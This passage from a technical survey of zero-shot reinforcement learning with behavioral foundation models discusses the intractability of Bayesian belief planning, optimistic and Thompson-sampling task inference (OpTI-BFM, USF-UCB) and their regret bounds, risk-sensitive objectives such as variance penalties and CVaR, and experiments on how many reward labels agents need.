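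The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. Suppose each of the twelve positions on the clock face has a reward of 0 or 1, independent of the others. At each position, the agent has either seen a 0, seen a 1 or not visited yet, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible beliefs. On a grid with 81 cells there are about 4 × 10³⁸. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the corresponding equation for unknown dynamics and calls it computationally intractable. *VariBASed* (2026) says that tracking the belief is usually intractable too, and approximates both the belief and the policy with neural networks trained across many tasks. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which Ollivier thinks is probably the better approach when the reward is not fully specified at test time.

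### Thompson sampling and optimism

Some methods reduce computation by not planning over future beliefs. Thompson sampling draws one reward at random from the current belief and follows the optimal policy for it. After new observations, the agent updates the belief and draws again. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, and Strens extended it from bandits to decision processes in 2000 (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026, *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*). An optimistic agent instead considers every reward that is still plausible and picks the policy whose best-case return across them is highest.

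Both methods earn 9.5 in the three-state example. Each acts on a single possible reward rather than on the average, which made state 3 look best. State 3 is not the best state under either reward, so neither method visits it. Each tries state 1 or 2, which reveals the reward.

Thompson sampling and optimism both give up deliberate information-gathering. Suppose one of ten states gives a reward of 1, the other nine give 0, and each is equally likely to be the best state. An eleventh state gives 0.01 if the best state is state 1, 0.02 if it is state 2, and so on up to 0.10. One visit to the eleventh state identifies the best state, so with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that goes there first earns 0.055 + 0.9 × 10 ≈ 9.06 on average. Thompson sampling and optimism never visit the eleventh state because it is never the best one. They try the ten states one after another until they find the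 best, and earn only 6.51 on average.

Thompson sampling also requires a belief to sample from, which is hard to construct in most decision processes. Ho and colleagues point out that an immediate reward is not a noisy measurement of a policy's long-term value. Behavioral foundation models make this easier because an immediate reward is a noisy measurement of φ(s)·z, and the successor features convert any estimate of z into a forecast of each policy's return.

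### Estimating the task vector from observed rewards

OpTI-BFM, the method of Rupf and colleagues, uses this structure. The agent begins with no reward labels. At every step it chooses a task vector, takes one action from the corresponding policy and observes a reward. It estimates z by minimizing

Σ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)·z)² + λ|z|²

over the states it has visited so far. The penalty λ|z|² makes the problem solvable even after a single observation. Setting the derivative to zero gives the ridge estimate

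ẑ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ) rᵢ  with  V = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

This is nearly the regression that computes z from labelled states, except that the agent's behavior determines which states are in the data. If a few labelled states are available beforehand, the agent can add them to the same sums. The weakness that Tu and colleagues found in least squares could be worse here, because frequently visited states dominate the fit.

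The matrix V records how much the agent has learned about each direction of z. If every state has its own feature, V is diagonal, and the entry for a state is λ plus the number of visits to it. The plausible task vectors form an ellipsoid around the estimate:

(z − ẑ)ᵀ V (z − ẑ) ≤ β²

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the agent has observed often and wide in the others. For the analysis, Rupf and colleagues take β from a standard result on linear bandits:

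β = √λ S + σ √(log(det V/λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ))

Here S is an upper limit on the length of the true z, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and d is the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid then contains the true z at all times.

The optimistic return of a policy is the largest value of w·ψ for any w in the ellipsoid. To compute it, write w as ẑ + u. The largest possible u·ψ is β√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), which the agent would obtain with u pointing along V⁻¹ψ. The rule is therefore to choose the z that maximizes

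ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

where s is the current state. The first term is the estimated return of π_z. The second is a bonus for policies that lead to features the agent knows little about. Because ψ covers everything the policy will encounter, the agent can set out for an unexplored region many steps away.

The three-state example shows how the bonus works. Suppose each state has its own feature, λ = 1, and β = 1.2, which is enough for both possible rewards when there is no noise. Staying in a state the agent has visited n times then scores 10 × (ẑ + 1.2/√(1 + n)), where ẑ is the estimate for that state. Suppose also that the true reward is (0, 1, 0.6) and the agent starts in state 3.

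| Agent visits | Reward seen | Score of state 1 | Score of state 2 | Score of state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before starting) | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| State 3 | 0.6 | 12 | 12 | 11.5 |
| State 1 | 0 | 8.5 | 12 | 11.5 |
| State 2 | 1 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |

The agent then stays in state 2. As the bonus there shrinks, it goes back to state 3 four more times, the last after about five thousand steps. Its return is about 8.7. Without the bonus, the estimate after the first step would be (0, 0, 0.3), and the agent would stay in state 3 and earn 6. The agent that planned with the correct prior would have earned 9 or 10, because its prior allowed only two possible rewards, while the optimistic agent had to visit state 3 to learn its reward.

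Finding the exact maximum is difficult because ψ is a neural network, so Rupf and colleagues draw 128 candidate vectors from a somewhat enlarged ellipsoid and take the highest-scoring one. They also test a Thompson sampling version. If the prior over z is Gaussian with covariance I/λ and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the belief over z is Gaussian with mean ẑ and covariance V⁻¹. The agent needs no search because it draws z directly from this distribution. With 50 features, the belief consists of 50 means and 1,275 distinct variances and covariances, so the agent can track it exactly. Planning over how the belief will change would still be intractable.

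### The regret bound

For the analysis, Rupf and colleagues divide the agent's experience into n episodes of equal length. Regret is the total return the agent loses compared with using the correct z from the start. They prove that its expected value is at most of order

d√n

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof requires four assumptions:

- The successor features are exact, and each policy picks the action with the highest ψ·z.
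- The reward is a weighted sum of the features plus independent noise with mean zero and no heavy tails.
- The agent finds the exact maximum of the optimistic rule.
- The features and the true z have bounded length.

If the ellipsoid contains the true z, the optimistic score of the chosen policy is at least as high as the true return of the best policy. The regret in an episode is then no more than the amount by which the agent overestimated its own policy, which is at most 2β√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ). So the agent can have large regret only when its policy leads to unfamiliar features. It then observes those features, V grows in their direction, and the same mistake causes less regret. There are only d directions to learn about, so the squares of the uncertainties √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), each capped at a constant, add up to at most about d log n. The sum of the uncertainties themselves is then at most about √(dn), and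 β multiplies this by about √d.

The bound on average regret per episode falls in proportion to d/√n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. With the 50 features used in the experiments, d/√n drops to 1 only after 2,500 episodes. The agent in those experiments matched one with labelled data after about five episodes, so the bound does not explain how quickly the method works in practice.

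The assumption about the reward is the least realistic. Suppose that states 1 and 2 in the example share one feature, and that a policy with a high weight on it goes to state 1. If the reward in state 1 is 0, the agent can lower the weight, but it has no policy that goes to state 2. Its best option is then to go to state 3, for a return of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Its average return is at most 7.7, compared with 9.5 when the features separate the two states. Better exploration cannot make up the difference, because the model does not contain the behavior the agent needs.

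Rupf and colleagues also derive a regret bound for inexact rewards and successor features. If the reward differs from its linear fit by up to ζ, the bound gains a term proportional to ζnd, so the agent may keep losing a constant amount in every episode. Errors in the successor features add a term that grows as n√n. The agent can lose only a limited amount per episode, so actual regret cannot grow faster than n, and a bound with this term guarantees nothing over many episodes.

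Rupf and colleagues' proof covers a version of the algorithm that chooses z at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. They recommend a version that chooses a new z at every step, which improved faster in their experiments. The proof does not extend to this version because ψ predicts what happens if the agent continues with the same policy. When z changes partway through an episode, the agent may never reach the predicted states. They leave analysis of the per-step version to future work.

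### USF-UCB and the open problem

Bagot and colleagues address the per-step problem directly. Their method, USF-UCB, uses the same ridge estimate and chooses the z that maximizes

ψ(s, z)·ẑ + √β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

The square root of β is only a difference in notation, because USF-UCB defines the ellipsoid with β where OpTI-BFM uses β². The rules differ only in that USF-UCB searches over all task vectors of a fixed length, while OpTI-BFM searches only those near the estimate. Bagot and colleagues show that the bonus is proportional to the standard error of the forecast return, so the agent favors policies whose returns it can predict least precisely.

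The bonus can miss useful exploration because ψ sums features over time, so opposite values cancel. On the clock face, a policy that divides its discounted time equally between 3 and 9 o'clock has successor features of zero and gets no bonus, even though the rewards at both positions would be informative. Bagot and colleagues acknowledge that the sum loses information and suggest training the model to also predict the products φφᵀ, which do not cancel.

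They measure regret differently from Rupf and colleagues. At every step, they measure how much less return the agent would get by following its currently chosen policy from there on than by following the policy for the true z. They don't score the agent simply on the rewards it collects, because an agent that switches between policies can sometimes do better than any one of them. For example, it might hold a position by alternating between two policies when no single policy would stay there. Learning such combinations would require training for the specific task.

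They prove that the regret after T steps is at most

2 Σ √βₜ √(ψₜᵀ Vₜ⁻¹ ψₜ)

where ψₜ is the forecast for the policy chosen at step t. This is the same inequality that begins the proof for OpTI-BFM, but they do not bound the sum. In a linear bandit, the vector that determines the agent's uncertainty is also the one that updates V, so large terms soon become small. In USF-UCB, the uncertainty depends on the long-run forecast ψ, while V grows only by the features of the one state the agent visits next. An agent could set out for an unexplored region, switch to another policy before arriving, and later set out again with its uncertainty about the region barely reduced. The lemma does not rule out that this continues indefinitely, with regret growing in proportion to T. Bagot and colleagues leave both a bound on the sum and the correct size of βₜ to future work, and in their experiments they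 set βₜ by hand.

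## When the average return is not the right objective

The mean-reward policy can be the wrong choice even if the agent never observes a reward, because a user may care about bad outcomes as well as the average. Suppose state 3 in the three-state example gives a reward of 0.45. The two equally likely reward functions are then (1, 0, 0.45) and (0, 1, 0.45), with γ = 0.9 as before.

| Behavior | Return if the reward is (1, 0, 0.45) | Return if the reward is (0, 1, 0.45) | Mean | Variance |
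|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Choose state 1 or 2 at random at each step | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay in state 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Staying in state 1 and choosing at random have the same zero-shot loss, but any penalty on the variance favors the random choice, which costs nothing on average. Ollivier proposes such a penalty in an appendix:

loss = −E_r [return of π_z on r] + λ Var_r [return of π_z on r]

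With λ = 0.1, the loss is −2.5 for staying in state 1, −4.5 for staying in state 3, and −5 for choosing at random.

The return in this formula is an expected return, averaged over any randomness in the agent's choices, so the penalty measures only how much the expected return depends on which reward is real. Suppose the agent tosses a coin once and then stays in state 1 or state 2 forever. Its expected return is 5 under either reward, so the penalty is zero, but the user gets either 10 or 0. An agent that tosses a new coin at every step gets returns close to 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Both agents have the occupancy (0.5, 0.5, 0), so no objective that depends only on the occupancy can distinguish them.

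### The variance under white-noise rewards

For the white-noise prior, the variance has a simple form. Let ρ(s) be the share of state s in the dataset, and let q_z(s) = d_z(s)/ρ(s) be the occupancy density of π_z. The density is 2 in a state that the policy visits twice as often as the dataset does. Writing E for an average over the dataset,

return = (1/(1 − γ)) × E[q_z(s) r(s)]

Once we know z, the reward can vary only in the regression's remainder, which is uncorrelated with the features. We can split q_z the same way, into a weighted sum of the features and a part q_z⊥ that is uncorrelated with them. The weighted sum of the features contributes nothing when multiplied by the remainder and averaged, so the return varies only through q_z⊥. For white noise, the variance of E[f(s) r(s)] is E[f(s)²] for any function f, and therefore

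Var(return given z) = E[q_z⊥(s)²] / (1 − γ)²

Ollivier states the result as Proposition 9, which describes a penalty on the projection of the occupancy density "onto the features". The derivation just before it projects onto the orthogonal complement of the features instead, and the derivation is correct. The projection onto the features determines how much the policy earns from φ(s)·z, which is the part of the reward that the agent knows. (The derivation also leaves the factor 1/(1 − γ) unsquared, but this only rescales λ.)

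The clock face shows how much the wording matters. Suppose the agent can jump to any position, the features are the cosine and sine, and the reward at each position has a standard deviation of 1 before the agent learns z. The fitted reward φ(s)·z is highest at 3 o'clock.

| Behavior | Expected return, relative to the best | Variance given z | Same formula with the projection onto the features |
|---|---|---|---|
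| Stay at 3 o'clock | 100% | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| Choose 2, 3 or 4 o'clock at random at each step | 91% | 19.5 | 13.8 |

Giving up 9 percent of the expected return removes about three quarters of the variance. A penalty that followed the wording of Proposition 9 would hardly change.

Because the density is squared, the penalty is larger when the agent concentrates its time in a few states, so it pushes the agent to visit more states. Ollivier suggests that skipping the projection and penalizing E[q_z(s)²] directly may be safer. This overstates the variance, giving 100 instead of 83.3 for staying at 3 o'clock, but it is simpler to compute. An agent that computes z from a limited number of labelled states is also slightly uncertain about φ(s)·z, and the projected formula leaves out this uncertainty.

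The penalized loss takes the variance over all rewards, including rewards with different task vectors. This adds a term that Ollivier leaves out of the calculation:

Var(return) = E_z [Var(return given z)] + Var_z [return of π_z on φ·z]

The added term measures how much the expected return varies across tasks, and penalizing it can lead the agent to do worse on some of them. If the expected return for some z exceeds the overall average by more than 1/(2λ), the agent can reduce its loss by lowering its return on that task. A user who wants protection against uncertainty about the reward should therefore penalize only the variance given z.

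### Why the penalty is hard to use

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that stays the same while the policy improves. The penalty is quadratic in the occupancy, so it does not correspond to any such reward. Differentiating the objective for one z, with the penalty on the variance given z, shows that a small change in the policy has the same effect as it would under the reward

φ(s)·z − (2λ/(1 − γ)) q_z⊥(s)

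This reward is lower in states where the policy spends more time, and it changes whenever the policy does. An agent that went to the state with the highest reward would lower the reward there and then have to go elsewhere.

In the proposed training algorithm, one network estimates the occupancy of each policy. Ollivier also points out that adding the penalty to this network's loss would make its estimates too flat without changing what the policies do. The penalty could still affect the features through the rich-get-richer dynamic, which depends on the estimated occupancy. Penalizing the variance of the estimated occupancy is then roughly the same as penalizing the variance of the features.

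The forward-backward method makes this easier. It models the occupancy density as F̄(z)·B(s), where F̄ is F averaged over starting states and actions, and B also serves as the features. A penalty on this product therefore acts on the features directly:

E[(F̄(z)·B(s))²] − (E[F̄(z)·B(s)])²

Ollivier suggests this as a way to avoid degenerate features but does not test it. The formula has to use the density without the projection, because F̄(z)·B(s) is a weighted sum of the features in B. No part of it lies outside their span, so the projected penalty would always be zero. If the model were exact, each policy would earn the same return on every reward with the same z. In a real model, the variance given z comes from the part of the occupancy that F and B do not represent.

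### Objectives that need random policies

Penalizing variance is useless if the agent has no policy that spreads its time. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the forward-backward method can satisfy its training conditions with deterministic policies alone. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions. If the objective is to use both actions equally often, every policy the agent has learned may be the worst possible.

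Their method, Soft FB, adds a bonus for randomness during training. The length of z sets the size of the bonus. At z = 0 the policy picks actions uniformly at random, and as the length approaches 1 it becomes deterministic. They prove that with exact training and enough dimensions in z, the learned policies include a nearly optimal one for any differentiable function of the occupancy. The proof takes the best policy for that function and mixes in a small amount of uniform randomness. The mixture gives every action a positive probability π(a|s), so log π(a|s) is finite and can serve as a reward. The mixture is the optimal policy for that reward plus the randomness bonus, so it is one of the policies that Soft FB learns. The proof uses only the continuity of the objective, so it also covers the minimum of several returns.

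The theorem does not identify which z to use, so at test time the agent draws 1,024 candidate vectors, estimates the occupancy of each one's policy and runs the policy with the best estimated score. Bagatella and colleagues tested this in a simple environment where the agent jumps once to a point on a plane and stays there. One task was to maximize the smaller of two returns, one for landing near a goal and the other for landing anywhere else. As with states 1 and 2, the best policy divides its probability equally between the two outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Soft FB scored 0.96 and the ordinary forward-backward method 0.79 when both used a separate generative model to estimate occupancies. With estimates from F and B alone, they scored 0.39 and 0.01, so accurate occupancy estimates mattered at least as much as the larger family of policies.

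On simulated robots, the corresponding task was to maximize the smaller of two average speeds, in different directions or at different joints. Soft FB scored 0.52 against 0.34 in a maze and 0.44 against 0.51 on a walker, with overlapping confidence intervals both times. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that deterministic policies may be enough for some of these objectives. In the maze, for example, an agent can achieve both speeds at once by moving diagonally.

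Soft FB does not address uncertainty about the reward. The user has to supply the objective exactly, and in the tasks above both rewards were known. A user with a list of possible rewards and their probabilities could supply the mean return across them minus a variance penalty, since this is a differentiable function of the occupancy, though the paper does not try this.

### Risk over a distribution of rewards

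PG-BROIL, a method that Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, does address reward uncertainty. It starts from a probability distribution over rewards, which may be a prior or a posterior inferred from human feedback, and maximizes

c × (mean return) + (1 − c) × CVaR

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. With c = 1, the method optimizes the mean reward, as in Proposition 2. In the three-state example, CVaR at the 5 percent level is 0 for staying in state 1 and 5 for choosing at random, so the random choice scores higher for any c below 1.

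A variance penalty lowers a policy's score for unexpectedly good returns, while CVaR does not. Suppose a fourth state gave 0.5 per step under one reward function and 2 under the other. Staying there would give a return of 5 or 20, which is never worse than choosing randomly between states 1 and 2. But the variance is 56.25, so with λ = 0.2 the penalized score is 12.5 − 11.25 = 1.25, compared with 5 for the random choice.

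PG-BROIL trains the policy by running it in the environment and computing its return under each of several sampled rewards. It then improves the policy for a weighted average of those rewards, with extra weight on the ones under which the policy currently does worst. The weights change as the policy improves. Giving all the weight to the worst cases (c = 0) made training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained this way had worse mean return and CVaR than the one trained with c = 0.2.

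In that task, a robot could take a shortcut through a region of uncertain reward. Crossing it was worth +5 on average but −500 with 5 percent probability. The robot went straight through when c was near 1 and took a longer path around the region when c was low.

Javed and colleagues also compared PG-BROIL with optimizing the posterior mean reward. A simulated robot had only three comparisons between human demonstrations from which to learn to collect trash and stay out of a gray area. The mean-reward agent collected 1.6 pieces per episode and PG-BROIL collected 8.4. The posterior mean gave about as much weight to being in the white area as to picking up trash, so the agent had little reason to collect trash. These figures are for the best value of c, 0.8, and they measure performance on one true task, not the average over the posterior.

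PG-BROIL trains a new policy for each distribution over rewards, so it is not a zero-shot method. Its predecessor, from *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), uses a linear program to optimize the same objective, but only works for finite environments with known dynamics.

Another approach is to protect against the worst reward in a set, which doesn't require knowing how probable each reward is. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the policy. If the rewards in each state can differ from a known reward by a vector of length up to α, the penalty in that state is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a deterministic choice and 0.71 for an even choice between two actions, so the penalty favors randomness. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022)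 derives the reward sets that correspond to other common penalties. The randomness bonus in Soft FB may therefore partly protect against a wrong reward, but the form of the bonus determines which rewards it covers, and these are not necessarily the ones that share a task vector.

### Risk when the reward is known

Other methods use successor features to limit a different risk, which comes from chance events that make the return vary even when the reward is known. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, train a model to predict the whole distribution of occupancies that a policy might produce, whereas successor features give only an average. For any new reward, the model gives the distribution of returns without further training. In a grid with random wind, it correctly predicted that one policy had the higher mean return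 and another the higher CVaR. Such a model would distinguish the agent that tosses one coin from the agent that tosses a new coin at every step. It evaluates policies it has been trained on and does not search for better ones.

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, choose among existing policies by the approximate score

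ψ·z + (β/2) zᵀΣz

where Σ is the covariance of the feature totals that a policy collects and a negative β makes the agent avoid risk. The task vector z is exact here, and only the feature totals vary. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, deal with costs that change, for example because obstacles move. Their agent adapts by retraining a single weight matrix, but it learns from the new costs and does not hedge against unknown ones.

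Exchanging the roles of z and the feature totals in the score of Gimelfarb and colleagues gives a rule for uncertain rewards. If z has mean ẑ and covariance V⁻¹, the expected return of a policy has variance ψᵀV⁻¹ψ. This is the quantity whose square root OpTI-BFM uses as an exploration bonus. A cautious agent could subtract it:

ψ·ẑ − κ √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

where κ sets the degree of caution. The rule needs no new training, but it can choose only among policies the agent already has, and it ignores any part of the reward that the features cannot express. It also steers the agent away from unfamiliar features, so an agent that could observe rewards would avoid the states it most needs to learn about.

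## Experiments in which the agent must discover the reward

Rupf et al. and Bagot et al. tested whether a pre-trained agent can work out its task from the rewards it receives while acting. They dropped Ollivier's premise that the reward is known in advance but left the pre-trained networks unchanged. The natural baseline is an agent that computes its task vector by regression on labelled states, and the number of labels it gets affects the comparison.

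### How many labels ordinary task inference needs

Current papers use thousands of labels. Tu and colleagues drew 10,000 labelled states per task from stored data for two common benchmarks, and 50,000 for a simulated humanoid. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) also used 10,000 labelled states to find a task vector of 50 numbers.

In principle, 50 labels could be enough. If the reward is an exact weighted sum of 50 features and the labels contain no errors, 50 states with linearly independent features determine z exactly. Errors in the labels change this. If the errors are independent with variance σ² and the regression has no penalty term, the estimate has covariance

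Cov(ẑ) = σ² V⁻¹  with  V = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

as Bagot and colleagues derive. V grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels, so the standard deviation of the estimate falls with the square root of that number.

Nakshbandi and colleagues prove a matching result for the fitted reward. Its average squared error over the labelled states is the part of the reward that the features cannot express, plus σ²m/N, where N is the number of labels and m the number of independent feature directions among them. The error is larger at states without labels. If the d features have a Gaussian distribution, standard regression theory gives σ²d/(N − d − 1) for the second term. With 50 features, the two formulas give:

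| Labels | Error from noise at labelled states | Error from noise at new states |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.83 σ² | 5.6 σ² |
| 100 | 0.50 σ² | 1.0 σ² |
| 500 | 0.10 σ² | 0.11 σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.005 σ² | 0.005 σ² |

With slightly more than 50 labels, the regression fits the labelled states fairly well but predicts the others badly. Nakshbandi and colleagues call the fit unstable up to the low hundreds of labels and start their tests at 10,000 labels. By these formulas, several hundred labels should be enough for a reward that varies across most states.

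Labels from a simulator contain no errors, but the part of the reward that the features cannot express has an effect similar to label errors, because it correlates with the features by chance in a limited sample. Sparse rewards also require more labels. Nakshbandi and colleagues note that in such tasks fewer than 1 percent of transitions carry a reward. If exactly 1 percent of states carry a reward, a random sample of 50 has a 61 percent chance of containing none, while a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 rewarded states.

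Beyond that point, more labels may not help much. Nakshbandi and colleagues compared a standard model with one trained with a penalty that pushes most of each state's features toward zero. They fitted rewards using between 10,000 labels and the whole dataset, and measured how closely the fitted reward followed the true reward or the distance to the goal. If the difference between the models came from noise in the estimates, it should shrink tenfold whenever the number of labels grows tenfold. It stayed roughly constant, so the penalized model's advantage came from its features. With 10,000 labels, the penalized model succeeded 48.4 percent of the time on a benchmark of mazes, puzzles and robot-arm tasks, compared with 38.0 percent for the standard model.

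A shortage of labels also does not explain why the success rate of Tu and colleagues' regression fell to 9.2 percent when it used 500 features in the maze. With 10,000 labels, the noise term is only about 0.05σ² at 500 features. It is twice as large at 1,000 features, yet success recovered to 22.0 percent. For 50 target poses of the simulated humanoid, regression on labelled states succeeded in 14 percent of attempts, while computing z from the target pose itself, which requires no reward labels, succeeded in 50 percent.

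An agent can infer its task from far fewer labels if it has learned which rewards to expect. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to turn 32 labelled states into a task vector. A second network had to predict the reward at other states from the vector alone. The training rewards came from a mixture of goal-reaching tasks, random linear functions and small random neural networks. The encoder only has to distinguish between rewards that are likely under its prior, instead of determining every weight from the labels as regression does.

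On a scale from 0 to 100, the method averaged 57 across all tasks. The forward-backward method averaged 24 and another successor-feature method 18, although both had 5,120 labels. The methods differed in their reinforcement learning algorithms as well as in the number of labels. On tasks that reward a particular velocity, the forward-backward method did better, scoring 64 against 34 for one simulated body and 51 against 20 for another. Two years later, the papers from October 2026 still use regression with thousands of labels.

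### OpTI-BFM on simulated robots

Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM, the optimistic method with the regret bound, on three simulated bodies (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped) with four reward functions each. They trained forward-backward models with 50 features on 10 million stored transitions, using three random seeds. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent observes a reward at every step. The "oracle" is the same pre-trained model with a task vector computed from 50,000 labelled states. The lower baseline is an agent that uses a new random task vector at each step.

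OpTI-BFM matched the oracle on all twelve tasks within five episodes, or 5,000 steps. It therefore used a tenth as many labels as the oracle, but the oracle might have done as well with fewer, and 5,000 is half of the more usual 10,000. If a person took two seconds to supply each label, 5,000 labels would still take almost three hours.

An agent that matches the oracle has found an equally good policy among those it already had, but an agent trained on the task from the start might do better. OpTI-BFM sometimes surpassed the oracle, which is possible because regression doesn't always select the best available policy.

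The Thompson sampling version lagged clearly behind OpTI-BFM on Cheetah, but it took slightly less time per step. On one graphics card, a step took 2.8 milliseconds with Thompson sampling, 3.6 with OpTI-BFM, and 0.8 with a fixed policy. LoLA, a black-box search that adjusts the task vector using only the returns it produces, improved more slowly than either method. Rupf and colleagues started LoLA from an uninformed vector, whereas the original method starts from the regression solution.

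The settings of each method were chosen separately for each body, by total return on the test tasks. A user who doesn't know the reward couldn't do this. The effect on OpTI-BFM is probably small, since only three values of a single setting were tried and the method worked well with all of them. LoLA was still slower, even though its settings were chosen from 18 combinations.

An agent that chose its task vector only at the start of each episode improved more slowly than the standard version, but reached the same performance within 50 episodes. In five episodes, it makes five choices, the first without any information, while the standard version makes 5,000. The regret bound covers only the per-episode version.

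Rupf and colleagues also tried a maze in which a four-legged robot receives a reward of 1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere. OpTI-BFM came close to the oracle's performance within a few episodes. In one task, it explored the whole maze and then settled in the goal cell within nine episodes. They had made the maze tasks easier to learn by giving the reward anywhere in the goal cell, instead of only in a small area around the goal, and by continuing the episode after the robot arrived so it could collect more rewards.

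### The value of the data the agent collects

An agent can earn high returns while it explores and still collect data that contain little information about the task. To check for this, Rupf and colleagues used plain regression to fit a new task vector to the first n transitions from each method, then ran the resulting policy. They did the same with data from the random agent and from an explorer that seeks unfamiliar states and ignores the reward.

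OpTI-BFM and the novelty-seeking explorer both collected data that led to better policies than the random agent's data did. OpTI-BFM and its Thompson sampling version also tended to need fewer transitions than the explorer. Rupf and colleagues attribute this to the use of rewards during exploration. Once an agent has found that a region yields little reward, it can use its remaining steps where a more accurate estimate would affect its choice of policy. On these tasks, then, the separate exploration phase that Touati and Ollivier proposed would probably have wasted steps.

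Rupf and colleagues also gave OpTI-BFM some labelled states, drawn at random from the training data, before the first episode. Initial performance rose quickly with the number of labels. Because the states come from all over the training data, they can give the agent information about places it would take many steps to reach. With enough labelled states, the method becomes ordinary task inference that continues to learn during deployment.

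The agent can also save labels by asking for them only when they are informative. In one variant, it requests the reward in state s only if

log(1 + φ(s)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(s)) ≥ κ

The left side measures how much the label would shrink the ellipsoid of plausible task vectors. Suppose each state has its own feature, the penalty λ is 1 and κ = 0.1. After n labels of a state, the left side is log(1 + 1/(1 + n)), so the agent requests nine labels there and then stops. On the easier tasks, this variant performed as well as the original with less than a tenth of the labels. A higher threshold saves more labels but requires more episodes, because the agent has to travel further between informative states. The variant therefore suits tasks in which getting a label takes much more effort than taking a step, such as when a person has to judge the result.

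### Rewards that change during deployment

A zero-shot agent that computes z once cannot follow a reward that changes later. Rupf and colleagues gave Walker a target speed that stayed constant for the first 10,000 steps of a 30,000-step episode and then gradually rose or fell. The reward was 1 at the target speed, fell to 0.5 at a difference of 2 and was 0 beyond that.

Standard OpTI-BFM had trouble tracking the changing reward. It weights all observations equally, so its estimate changes slowly once it has collected many. For example, if a state gives a reward of 1 on 1,000 visits and then 0 on the next 100, the average observed reward is still 0.91.

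The remedy is to multiply the weight of every old observation by a factor ρ, slightly below 1, at each step. With ρ = 0.99, the weighted average in this example falls to 0.37 after 100 visits. Walker followed the target speed more closely with this discounting.

Discounting too quickly also hurt performance. The weights of all past observations add up to at most 1/(1 − ρ), which is 100 for ρ = 0.99. With 50 features, the agent never has more than the equivalent of two labels per feature, so the ellipsoid stops shrinking. Rupf and colleagues found that the agent could then settle on poor behavior. The best ρ depends on how fast the reward changes, which a user may not know in advance.

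### USF-UCB on a grid

Bagot and colleagues tested USF-UCB, which uses nearly the same rule as OpTI-BFM, as a proof of concept on a 9 × 9 grid where the agent can move up, down, left or right. The agent has nine features, either all cluster features or all Laplacian features. Cluster features divide the grid into nine 3 × 3 blocks, and each feature is 1 inside its block and 0 elsewhere. Laplacian features are smooth patterns over the grid, like the waves in a Fourier series, and some vary faster from cell to cell than others.

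They first let the agent explore without any reward and measured how fast its uncertainty about z shrank. It shrank at least as fast as that of an explorer programmed to seek out the least-visited cells. The agent didn't visit every cell, because with cluster features any cell in a block gives the same information, so it has no reason to walk into the far corners. This saves steps if the reward is uniform within each block, but the agent could easily miss a special reward in one corner.

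In the main test, Bagot and colleagues drew ten random task vectors and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each observed reward. With both kinds of features, the estimate came close to the true z, and the agent was following the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 steps. This figure depends partly on the schedule for the exploration bonus, which they set by hand to full strength for the first 50 steps and then reduced to zero by step 150.

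Labelling every cell once would take 81 labels. With cluster features, the covariance formula gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.3/√n after n labels in its block. Nine labels per block bring this down to 0.1, compared with a typical weight size of 1. An agent that divided 150 steps evenly among the blocks would reach 0.07. Learning online therefore takes more labels here than the regression needs for a good estimate, partly because the agent has to walk from block to block. Bagot and colleagues claim only that the number of labels is not prohibitive. They did not compare their agent's rewards with those of another online method, and they name larger environments and stronger baselines as the next step.

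### Noise, model errors and rewards outside the features

Apart from noise, the rewards in the grid are exact weighted sums of the features. The rewards for Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped have no noise, but the features can't express them exactly. Rupf and colleagues therefore ran three further tests on Cheetah under worse conditions.

The agent learned more slowly as more Gaussian noise was added to the observed rewards, which lie between −1 and 1. At a standard deviation of 10, learning was still slow even when the ellipsoid was widened to allow for the noise. The covariance formula predicts this, because ten times the standard deviation requires a hundred times as many labels for the same precision.

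The next experiment split each reward into a weighted sum of the features and a remainder, and made the remainder larger or smaller. When the remainder was far larger than in the original rewards, the results became erratic, and OpTI-BFM did slightly worse than the oracle on some tasks after ten episodes. This may be because OpTI-BFM uses the linear model both to fit the reward and to decide where to collect data, while the oracle's labelled states come from an independent source. Neither agent can represent the remainder, and the comparison does not measure how much performance both lose as a result.

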